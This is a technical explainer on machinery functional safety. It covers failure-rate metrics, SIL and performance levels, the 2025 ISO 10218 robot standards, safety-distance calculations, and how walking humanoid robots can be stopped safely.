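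A random hardware failure happens when a component wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time, such as when a contact welds shut or a transistor short-circuits. Engineers can't say when a particular contactor will fail, but they can estimate an average failure rate from experience with thousands of them.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance. If someone draws a scanner's protective zone half a metre too short, every scanner with that setting will respond too late, however reliable its electronics are. Hauke and colleagues describe a two-channel circuit in which two ordinary controllers share a power supply. An overvoltage can disable both, even if they are different models.

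Software faults are always systematic, because code does not wear out. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software, two or three per 1,000 in well-written software, and fewer than one per 10,000 in the Space Shuttle's software. These counts can't be converted into failures per hour, because an error has an effect only under certain conditions, and nobody knows how often those conditions will occur. A learned controller has the same problem, and only statistical testing could provide a failure rate for it.

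The probability figures in the safety standards cover random hardware failures, with an allowance for some causes that affect several channels at once. They exclude programming errors and wrong specifications, which the standards address through rules for the development process.

### What the figures measure

A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the safety function from working. A failure that stops the machine for no reason counts as safe. Five quantities describe how well a design copes with dangerous failures:

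- **PFH** is the average frequency of dangerous failure of a safety function, per hour.
- **Probability of failure on demand (PFD)** is the chance that the function will not work when something calls for it.
- **Diagnostic coverage** is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect.
- **Common-cause failure** is the failure of several channels for the same reason, such as heat, dirt or a voltage surge.
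- **Hardware fault tolerance** is the number of hardware faults that a design can suffer and still perform its function. It is 0 for a single channel and 1 for two channels if either can stop the machine.

The choice between probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) and probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) depends on how often the safety function has to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Workers may open a machine's gate several times a shift, so machine builders nearly always use PFH. An emergency valve in a chemical plant may be needed less than once a year, so its engineers use PFD.

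For a single channel, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly the rate of undetected dangerous failures multiplied by half the interval between tests, because a hidden fault lasts half that interval on average. If the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the test is yearly, the PFD is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.002. The function would fail in about one out of 450 emergencies.

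| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High or continuous demand: PFH (per hour) | PL for the same PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Not used for machinery |

A PFH of 10⁻⁷ means an average of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. The average is across many machines, and no single machine will last that long. If 10,000 machines with this PFH ran day and night, about nine of them would lose the safety function each year. Someone would be hurt only if the function were needed before anyone found the fault.

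Lundteigen suggests that the machinery standard IEC 62061 leaves out SIL 4 because people work so closely with machines. At SIL 4, human errors would have to introduce fewer than one dangerous fault in about 100 million hours, which is hard to achieve when operators and technicians intervene often.

### A Siemens emergency stop, calculated

An application example that Siemens published in 2023 has a button with two contacts, a safety controller with input and output modules, and two contactors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reproduces its dangerous failure rates under both machinery standards:

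| Part of the chain | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation (controller and modules) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The evaluation figure is the sum of 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module, 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor and its PROFIsafe communication, and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. Calculated under ISO 13849-1, the whole chain has one dangerous failure in about 15,000 years of operation. This rate is well below the PL e limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and supports PL e, the highest performance level. It would also fall within the SIL 4 band, but a machine builder cannot claim SIL 4.

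The two standards' failure rates for the same contactors differ by a factor of five, probably because of how they treat common-cause failure. The IEC 62061 calculation assumes that 10 per cent of dangerous failures affect both contactors, while Hauke and colleagues explain that the simplified method of ISO 13849-1 assumes 2 per cent. The button's figure differs in the other direction, probably because ISO 13849-1 limits the reliability that a designer may claim for each channel. For this class of circuit, the limit is an average of 2,500 years between dangerous failures. Both totals reach the top level for machinery, so the differences don't affect the result here, but they could in a design close to a boundary between levels.

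A real robot arm can add more to the total failure rate than the contactors do. Doosan Robotics gives a PFH of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ for its arms' immediate power cut with brakes, and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for their controlled stops. If one of these arms replaced the contactors, the total would be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ with the power cut, which is still in the PL e range. With a controlled stop it would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the PL d range. A better button or controller could not bring that total into the PL e range, because the arm's own PFH is already too high.

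### What a common cause does to a redundant pair

Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw whose door switch opens a contactor when someone opens the door. A contactor's failure rate depends on how often it operates. Ten per cent of a batch of this type fail dangerously within 2 million operations. If the door opens once a day, the average time to a dangerous failure is about 55,000 years. If it opens once a minute for 16 hours a day, which Lundteigen admits is a little unrealistic, the average falls to 57 years, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Automatic tests detect 75 per cent of these failures, so dangerous failures go undetected at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

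Two such contactors can lose the stop in two ways. Each may fail independently before an inspection finds the first fault, or one cause may disable both. Lundteigen's formula adds the two:

PFH = ((1 − β) × λ)² × T + β × λ

Here λ is the undetected failure rate of one contactor, T is the time between inspections, and β is the share of failures with a common cause. With yearly inspections (8,760 hours), the results are:

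| β | Independent failures | Common cause | Total PFH | Improvement over one contactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | About 230 times |
| 2% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | About 40 times |
| 10% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | About 10 times |

This pair is ten times better than one contactor, so Hauke and colleagues overstate a little, at least for this case, when they write that a common-cause factor of 10 per cent wipes out the benefit of redundancy almost completely. But nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. More frequent inspections or a third contactor of the same kind would therefore barely help, while a separate cable route or better surge protection might.

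Designers seldom know the true value of β. ISO 13849-1 replaces it with a 100-point checklist, on which a two-channel design needs at least 65 points. Protection against dirt and electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, using different technologies earns 20, and physically separating the channels earns 15. A design can therefore pass with two identical channels, which may share the same design error.

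A process-industry example in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) shows how much such assumptions matter. Three pressure sensors and a controller close two valves in an emergency, and the first calculation gives a risk reduction factor (1 divided by the PFD) of 777. Common-cause failures account for about nine-tenths of the valves' share of the PFD. A second calculation for the same equipment uses a larger common-cause factor for the sensors and includes tests that miss some faults, such as a yearly valve test that does not check for internal leaks. The risk reduction factor falls to 295. Both results are in the SIL 2 band, but the difference between them is a good reason not to rely on the third significant digit of any PFD or PFH.

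### Why a low PFH earns no SIL

ABB's guide to SIL methodology lists three conditions that a safety function has to meet. They cover its failure rate or probability, limits on its architecture, and its systematic capability, which is a measure of how well the development process has guarded against systematic failures.

With one contactor, the saw's door switch and contactor together have a PFH of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, low enough for SIL 2. But IEC 62061 also sets an architectural limit, based on hardware fault tolerance and the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. That share is 85 per cent for this contactor, which limits a design with no hardware fault tolerance to SIL 1. Lundteigen therefore adds a second contactor, which raises the limit to SIL 2 and lowers the PFH to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The rule makes sense because failure data are uncertain, and a second channel still helps if the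 published rate turns out to be wrong.

Systematic capability depends on work that begins long before anyone calculates a PFH, including the hazard analysis that sets the target. For the saw, Lundteigen scores the severity of the injury at 4, the highest value, because the blade could kill someone or take off an arm. She gives 4 for how often people are exposed, 3 for how likely the dangerous event is and 3 for how hard it would be to avoid harm. The last three scores add up to 10, which at that severity requires SIL 2 under a matrix in IEC 62061. These scores are judgements, and a total of 11 would have required SIL 3.

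The next step is to write the safety requirements. In the template of Hauke and colleagues, these include the machine's safe state, its behaviour when the power fails, the response time of each safety function and the conditions for restarting. Someone from outside the project should preferably check the requirements, because a designer who follows them exactly will carry any omission into the design.

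Engineers check each stage of development against the one before it, then test the finished function against the original requirements. The checks become stricter at higher performance levels (PL). For software at PL c, Hauke and colleagues consider it enough for programmers to write their own specification and have coworkers review it. At PL e, the project manager may have to write the specification, and a more independent person may have to take part in the review.

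IEC 61508 also requires a functional safety assessment by people who did not do the work, and the higher the SIL, the more independent they have to be. For PROFIsafe devices, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's laboratories test only whether a device follows the protocol. Outside bodies such as the German inspection organisation TÜV assess the device as a whole and how the manufacturer developed it.

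## What ISO 10218 requires of industrial robots and their surroundings

ISO 10218 sets how reliable each stop on an industrial robot must be and how installers should protect people near the arm. New editions of both parts came out in February 2025. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) reports that experts from more than 20 countries spent close to eight years on them.

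### The robot, the application and the cell

Part 1 covers the robot arm, its controller and the device for programming it, as the manufacturer sells them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery", because much of the danger depends on how the buyer uses it. An arm that moves hot metal bolts needs different safeguards from one that moves boxes of paper tissues.

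ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished machine. It defines a robot application as the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery, and a robot cell as an application with its safeguards in place. The safeguards can be fences, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

Manufacturers must comply with Part 1, and integrators, the firms that build cells, must comply with Part 2. A factory that buys an arm and installs it itself must also follow Part 2. Nelson Shea (2025) warns in *Warning! Explicit Content* that many such users may not realise this. She works for Universal Robots and chaired the group that revised the standard.

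The manufacturer provides the stopping functions and measures the arm's stopping time and distance using a method in a binding annex of Part 1. The integrator then decides what triggers a stop and how far away to detect people. Both parts also cover moving the robot without drive power, which rescuers need to do if an arm has pinned someone.

The standard applies only to workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes medical and household robots and the hazards of a moving base. It therefore covers an arm mounted on a driverless truck, but not the hazards of the truck driving or of a balancing robot falling over.

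### More than twenty safety functions

According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required a few safety functions, and the new edition requires more than 20. She thinks the biggest conceptual change is that the standard now states requirements that careful readers previously had to infer. Other requirements are new, and she writes that every robot manufacturer has gaps to close. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223.

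For the robot's safety functions, the 2011 edition asked for PL d with a category 3 architecture, or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1. (Category 3 is an ISO 13849-1 term for a design that keeps working after any single fault, and has nothing to do with stop categories.) The new Part 2 instead gives each safety function its own default level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists four of them:

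| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a safeguard controls | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop, for example when an operator lets go of a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

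An integrator can depart from a default level only after a more thorough risk assessment, with more paperwork. The emergency stop has the lowest default level of the four, which makes sense because it only supplements the other safeguards. The Siemens circuit described earlier reaches PL e, two levels higher than this default.

The new edition also no longer requires redundancy. A manufacturer can now meet PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 260 years. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) point out in *New standards for industrial robots* that this permits a single channel with automatic tests.

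ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article by a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains where the unusual number comes from. A single tested channel reaches it if the average time to a dangerous failure is 62 years and the tests find 90 per cent of dangerous failures. The old rule accepted two channels whose tests found only 60 per cent, and such a pair could have a worse PFH. The writer recalls years of debate over the change and argues that design errors in complex electronics are a bigger worry than random breakdowns.

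That argument is a good one, but a single-channel robot gives up the margin that a second channel provides against wrong failure data.

### Small, slow and weak robots

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has to meet three limits:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms;
- its tool cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second;
- it cannot push with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram object.

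The Class I limits apply to what the hardware can do, so a faster arm that software restricts to 250 millimetres per second belongs in Class II, as do most other industrial robots. Safety functions in a Class I robot need to meet only PL b or SIL 1.

The force limit draws on a University of Mainz study of when pressure on the body begins to hurt. Ferraro and colleagues, of Italy's workplace accident insurance institute, Inail, report that 50 newtons is below the study's pain threshold for every part of the body. Over the smallest contact area in the test, half a square centimetre, this force produces 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the threshold. They found a contact area of one square centimetre elsewhere in the same test method and asked for clarification. A pointed tool can remove this protection, because the same 50 newtons applied over one square millimetre produces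 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

A Class I robot whose own stop reaches only PL b is therefore not good enough for a dangerous tool that requires a protective stop at PL d. Improving the gripper's circuit does not help, because the stop depends on both the robot and the gripper. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a robot stop at PL b in series with a gripper stop at PL c. Without exact failure rates, the integrator can claim only PL b for the pair. An independent function, such as keeping the gripper closed, can still have a higher level.

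### Normal stops and cybersecurity

The new edition makes the normal stop a safety function. This stop is for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift, and must bring the machine to rest without, for example, dropping the load. IBF Solutions says the change should also discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. That habit can wear out the brakes on arms whose emergency stop cuts the power immediately.

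Manufacturers and integrators must also assess cybersecurity risks that could affect safety. An intruder who raises a speed limit or shrinks a scanner's protective zone disables a safety function without breaking any hardware, and PFH does not account for such attacks. The standard refers to IEC TS 63074, which relies on the industrial security standard IEC 62443. ISO 10218 also includes, for the first time, requirements for sending safety data over networks, both inside the robot and between the robot and other controllers. These requirements mostly follow the black-channel approach of protocols such as PROFIsafe.

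### Adoption by the end of 2026

The standards bodies of 34 European countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, had until September 2025 to adopt the new Part 1. Under the European foreword in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), they have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The British edition of Part 2, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), is identical to the international text.

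Both parts became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, when *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal. But the same decision repeals the Directive's entire list of harmonised standards from 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive.

In October 2026 the Commission was preparing its first list of standards for the Regulation and expected to publish it by the end of the year, according to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*. The list should include most current standards, some with restrictions where they do not cover a new legal requirement, such as protection against corruption of software and data. The committee member from Analog Devices did not know whether ISO 10218 would need another revision for the Regulation.

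The US national standard, R15.06-2025, contains both parts of ISO 10218 in full. ANSI, the American standards institute, gives its publication date as 29 October 2025. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported the release of a third part in January 2026. This part covers the day-to-day use of robot cells and has no ISO counterpart. Van der Hoeven (2025) wrote in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that Canada was preparing to publish the ISO text as Z434.

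### Working without a fence

In a collaborative application, a person and a robot work in the same protected space. The detailed rules were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, until most of them moved into Part 2 of ISO 10218 in 2025. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be shown to be safe for a person and a robot to share a space. For example, a light arm with rounded edges can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

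The two main methods differ in whether the robot may touch anyone. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people, and the robot slows down or changes its path as they approach. If someone gets too close, a protective stop must bring the robot to rest before contact. Designers often choose a category 2 stop because the robot can hold its position under power and resume work when the person has left. A safety function checks that the robot does not move in the meantime. The 2025 edition calls this a monitored standstill. Ferraro and colleagues note that the standard no longer counts it as a separate collaborative method.

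Power and force limiting allows contact but must keep it harmless. The integrator works out where the robot could hit or trap someone, then sets its speed and force accordingly. IBF Solutions distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps the body part. Pressure limits matter most for edges and tools, and force limits matter most for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. The limits are in an informative, non-binding annex of Part 2, whereas the annex on separation distance is binding.

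With this method the stop begins only after contact, so the robot's speed beforehand matters a great deal. Suppose an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second needs 0.1 seconds to detect a collision and start braking. It travels 25 millimetres in that time. If it has trapped a body part whose resistance rises by 10 newtons per millimetre, the force reaches 250 newtons before braking begins. (The numbers are illustrative, and a real arm would also give way a little.) An arm that locks its brakes after stopping keeps pressing, so a stop in which the arm first yields, like the "reflex stop" on Doosan's arms, is better suited to cases when a body part is trapped.

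A third method, hand-guided control, lets a person lead the arm by hand. If the risk assessment requires an enabling switch, the integrator must add one to any robot that lacks it.

### Deriving the separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring, scanners and light curtains depend on detecting people far enough away, and ISO 13855 gives the method for calculating that distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines the overall response time, T, as the time from the sensor's reaction until the safeguard has achieved the intended reduction in risk, which for an arm usually means that it has stopped. Someone who walks through a light curtain towards a moving arm at speed K covers a distance of K × T in that time.

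A hand can also pass some way between the beams before the curtain reacts. If C is that extra distance, the curtain has to be at least this far from the danger:

S = K × T + C

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the approach speed, K, as 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for a walking person. The designer first calculates the minimum distance, S, using the higher speed. If S is above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate it using the walking speed, but the new result may not be below 500. T is the sum of the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. Engineers can measure T ten times and use the longest result.

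C depends on the smallest object that the sensor can reliably detect. For a light curtain that detects objects 40 millimetres thick, C is 208 millimetres. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives 388 millimetres for objects 55 millimetres thick, which is enough for a forearm and outstretched hand. For objects 70 millimetres thick, it gives 850 millimetres, because a whole arm may get through undetected.

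The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 replaces C with a reaching distance, DDS, and a supplement, Z, for effects such as measurement error. But the older formula still applies to robot cells built to the new ISO 10218-2, which cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date. The European Commission has listed the 2024 edition as a harmonised standard. For a plain light curtain with no supplements, the two formulas are the same.

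### An arm behind a light curtain

Take the joint from the earlier stopping example, which turns at 180 degrees per second and comes to rest in 0.31 seconds under controlled braking. A light curtain that detects 40-millimetre objects guards the arm, and the curtain, safety controller and drive together need 0.09 seconds before braking begins. T is then 0.40 seconds. With the hand speed, S is 1,008 millimetres. This is above 500, so the designer may use the walking speed:

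S = 1,600 × 0.40 + 208 = 848 millimetres

The table's other rows use the power cuts from the same example, in which the brake engages after 0.1 seconds. The last column assumes the arm and its load can reach 1.3 metres in every direction and that light curtains guard all four sides of a square cell.

| Stop | T | S | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled braking, level movement | 0.40 s | 848 mm | 18 m² |
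| Power cut, level movement | 0.50 s | 1,008 mm | 21 m² |
| Power cut, downward swing | 0.92 s | 1,680 mm | 36 m² |

The arm needs less than 7 square metres for its own movements, so most of the floor is there to give it time to stop. Every additional tenth of a second of stopping time moves each light curtain out by 16 centimetres. A fence can stand much closer, so most cells have one on the sides where nobody needs access.

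A robot with a heavier load or a faster program can take longer to stop, so an existing light curtain may be too close. Part 1 includes safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. With these, an integrator can set T in advance, and the robot slows down whenever it could not otherwise stop within that time.

With some sensors, the limits of detection add more to the required safety distance than stopping time does. DGUV calculates the distance for a camera system mounted above a robot, with a T of 0.3 seconds, in which a person walks 480 millimetres. The total distance is 973 millimetres if the system can detect objects of 55 millimetres, 1,450 for 70 and 1,580 for 200. A faster brake would shorten this distance much less than a sensor that can recognise a forearm.

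The formula does not cover people who run, jump or fall. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.40 seconds, so they would reach the arm in the first row of the table before it stopped.

### When the robot moves too

A fixed light curtain guards the whole space that the arm can reach. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to the moving robot itself, so the calculation also has to include how far the robot travels before it stops. For a person who may approach from any direction, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 uses:

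S = K × T + DDS + SM + Z

Pilz gives the robot's own movement, SM, as:

SM = v₀ × T − (d ÷ 2) × tₘ² + (a ÷ 2) × tₛ²

The first term is the distance the robot would cover at its starting speed, v₀, without slowing down. The second subtracts the reduction in distance from braking at a rate d for a time tₘ. The third allows for the robot still speeding up, at a rate a, during the safety system's response time, tₛ. In this form, the equation leaves out the extra distance a robot travels while braking if it has sped up first. A cautious designer can set v₀ to the highest speed the robot could reach and a to zero.

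Suppose a tool is moving towards someone at 1,000 mm/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the robot then brakes at 5,000 mm/s², stopping after another 0.2 seconds. At full speed the tool would travel 300 mm in that time, but braking reduces this by 100 mm, so SM is 200 mm. For the DGUV camera system that detects objects of 70 mm, this raises S from 1,450 to 1,650 mm.

At 250 millimetres per second, the same robot would stop 0.15 seconds after detection. SM would fall to about 31 millimetres and S to about 1,240 millimetres. The robot can therefore slow down as the person approaches and keep working until they are about 40 centimetres closer than they could safely come at full speed. The reduction is modest because nearly a metre of the distance comes from the sensor and does not depend on the robot's speed. A full calculation would also add the uncertainty in the robot's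 measured position.

### Wheeled robots

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including the wheeled platforms that carry goods or robot arms around factories. It requires brakes that engage when the truck loses power, like those in a robot arm. A stationary truck is therefore fail-passive, but a moving one needs a clear path while it brakes. Trucks usually have a laser scanner that triggers a stop when someone enters a protective field ahead.

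The field has to grow with speed, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed. Suppose a truck takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1 m/s². It stops within 0.28 metres from 0.5 m/s, but needs about 1.6 metres from 1.5 m/s. A field long enough for the higher speed would keep stopping the truck in narrow aisles, so the controller switches between fields as the speed changes. The speed measurement is therefore part of the safety function, because a reading that is too low would make the controller select a field that is too short.

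Loads and slopes lengthen the stop. If a load doubles the truck's mass and the braking force stays the same, the truck needs 2.7 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. An empty truck going down a 5 per cent slope needs about the same distance. With both the load and the slope, gravity almost cancels the braking force, and the truck would roll for more than 100 metres. The manufacturer therefore has to design the brakes and fields for the heaviest load on the steepest permitted slope.

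DGUV lists two further supplements for vehicles in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, one for weakening brakes and one for low ground clearance, where a foot may not fit under the chassis. Stronger brakes can shorten the field only so far, because a hard stop can throw the load forward or tip over a tall truck.

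## Walking robots: why cutting the power is not safe

A walking robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a driverless truck brakes and stays upright on its wheels. The robot's designers therefore have to find another safe state and show that the robot can reach it from any point in its stride.

### What happens when the torque goes

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average humanoid robot a height of 163 centimetres and a weight of 66 kilograms. Most of that weight is high above two small feet. Without torque, the hips and knees fold, and the robot slumps or falls onto whatever is beside it. Brakes in the joints would prevent the folding, but a robot with every joint locked in mid-stride still tips over, so Prather and Keller advise designers to assume that a locked pose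 is unstable.

The simplest model of balance treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with a point mass on top of a weightless leg. Suppose the mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a plausible height for the average humanoid. If it starts one centimetre off balance and nothing corrects it, it will be about 14 centimetres off a second later. Falling all the way to the floor releases about 500 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from five metres. If the robot topples like a rigid rod pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, faster than an object dropped from the same height.

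### Why the robot has to finish its step

The support polygon is the outline around all the points where a robot touches the ground. With both feet down, it includes the floor between them, and with one foot down, it shrinks to a single sole. A motionless robot stays up as long as its centre of mass is above this area. A moving robot can still fall from that position, because momentum can carry its centre of mass past the edge.

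The capture point takes the momentum into account. The review *Dynamic Walking* (2020) describes it as the spot where the robot would have to put its foot in order to stop completely. In the pendulum model, Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026), in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, calculate it as:

ξ = x + v ÷ √(g ÷ H)

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, v its speed, H its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. A robot can stop without moving its feet only if the capture point is inside the support polygon, according to *Instantaneous Capture Input for Balancing the Variable Height Inverted Pendulum* (2021). *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) applies the same test to four-legged robots, which have a larger support polygon.

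The robot with its mass at 0.9 metres is walking at 0.8 metres per second. The square root is 3.3, so the capture point is 24 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. A stop command arrives when the robot is on one foot with its centre of mass directly above the ankle. The foot extends 15 centimetres in front of the ankle, so the capture point is 9 centimetres beyond the toes, and the robot tips forward over them if it freezes. Below about 0.5 metres per second, the capture point would have been under the foot and the robot could have stopped where it was, at least in the forward direction.

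At the higher speed, the robot has to put its other foot down quickly. Even if it keeps all its weight on its toes, the 9-centimetre distance grows to 25 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, so it has to step to a point about 40 centimetres in front of the standing ankle. If the foot takes 0.5 seconds to land, that point is 63 centimetres in front of the ankle, which may be farther than the leg can reach.

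A walking robot that can't come to a stop within two steps can rarely do so by taking more. Kyriakopoulos and colleagues call a state "N-step capturable" if the robot can come to a stop from it within N steps, and they give a formula for how far the capture point can be from the standing foot in such a state. For a robot with point feet whose steps take 0.4 seconds and are at most half a metre long, the capture point can be at most 13 centimetres ahead of the standing foot at the start of a step if the robot is to stop in one step. The limit is 17 centimetres for two steps and 18 for any number of steps.

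Kyriakopoulos and colleagues built these limits into a program that plans footsteps. In simulations of the humanoid Digit, the robot slowed down and stepped on the spot when a door expected to be open turned out to be closed. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the pendulum model, but a real robot also has swinging arms and flexible joints, and may walk on slippery floors.

A walking robot's stopping time depends on when in its stride the command arrives. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a paper from Siemens, notes that a robot with both feet down can slow quickly, whereas one on a single foot generally has to complete its step first. It adds that hard braking may itself push the robot past the point of recovery. For a humanoid, unlike a fixed arm, the fastest stop may therefore not be the safest.

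### Standing, crouching, sitting or falling

The table compares four positions in which a humanoid could end a stop. For the average robot, the assumed height of the centre of mass is 90 centimetres when standing, 55 when crouching, 30 when sitting on the floor and 12 when lying down. The figures are rough estimates.

| End state | Power and control | Energy a later fall would release | Clear floor |
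|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Continuous power and balance control | 500 joules | 8 m², in case it falls |
| Crouching | Continuous, with heavily loaded knees | 280 joules | 4 m², in case it falls |
| Sitting on the floor | Balance control on the way down, then none | 120 joules, if it tips over | About 1 m² |
| Controlled fall | Less than a second of control, then none | None, because it has already fallen | 1 m² if the controller can steer the fall, otherwise 8 m² |

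The 8 square metres come from an example by Prather and Keller, who suggest a keep-out zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction of travel. They do not propose it as a rule. They also suggest that when someone approaches, a robot should keep both feet on the ground in a pose that would make it fall away from the person if the power failed.

Standing is the quickest of these states to reach and the easiest to resume work from, but it lasts only while everything works. Crouching lowers the energy of a fall by nearly half but makes the motors hot. Of the three, only sitting ends with the power off, as a factory arm's stop does. The robot sits without hitting the floor hard and then has little height left to fall, but sitting takes longer, and the folding legs can trap a hand. A sensible sequence might be to stand still first, sit down once the floor is clear,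 and then remove power. These would be intermediate safe states of the kind that IEC 61508 allows. None of this helps if the battery or a leg motor has failed, because the robot will then fall.

Researchers have therefore studied how to make falls less damaging. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shi, Lyu and Wang simulated a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in 162 situations that included hard pushes and broken joints. Removing all torque gave the worst results on all three measures: contact force, the energy of the moving parts and impacts inside the joints. Holding the starting pose did somewhat better. A program trained to fall well achieved the lowest contact force and energy by bracing the robot's arms in a triangle.

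In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a similar program and compared it with "damping mode", in which the motors resist movement without holding a posture. Over more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons with the trained program and 3,138 with damping. On a real G1, they measured peak impulse, which is force added up over time, and found a reduction of 22 per cent. This is useful but much smaller than the 68 per cent reduction in their abstract, which is for simulated contact force and compares the program with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls.

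These results concern damage to the robot. Meng and colleagues' training penalised a blow to the robot's head or hands 1,000 times as heavily as one to its shins, and did not take nearby people into account. An arm that swings out to protect an expensive camera could hit somebody. Their fall detector gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning before impact. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 66 centimetres, well under half the height of an average humanoid.

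Padding needs no power or warning to work. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. In a test with a 5-kilogram weight dropped from one metre, a 12-millimetre layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. The researchers simulated 400 falls after a power loss, along with other accidents, to decide where a 42-kilogram humanoid needed pads. Bare joints failed after about 20 drops onto concrete and damaged the floor, while padded ones still worked after 40. Such padding is fail-passive, but the tests do not establish what a fall like this would do to a person underneath.

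### A humanoid in a factory cell

The Siemens study, published in August 2026, tested how far an ordinary factory safety system can control a walking robot. A Unitree G1 carried a one-inch cube between two workstations along a conveyor, in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. The cell also had an emergency stop button.

The outer part of the system was conventional. The light curtain and button fed a safety controller, which sent its stop command to the robot by PROFIsafe over a radio link. Engineers can assess all these devices with ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, and the researchers chose parts capable of performance level e. Someone had to acknowledge each stop on a screen before the robot could restart. The robot also had a laser sensor that stopped it in front of obstacles, but the researchers left this out of the safety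 argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

In the Siemens emergency-stop example described earlier, two contactors cut the motor's power. The humanoid cell has no contactors. Its stop command goes to a program on the robot's own Linux computer, which calls the manufacturer's balancing policy to bring the robot to a standing halt. The computer is an ordinary commercial model without a safety rating, and the balancing policy is proprietary and has no known dangerous failure rate. The researchers therefore claim no PL or SIL for the whole chain, and they locate the gap where the receiving program hands over to the balancing policy.

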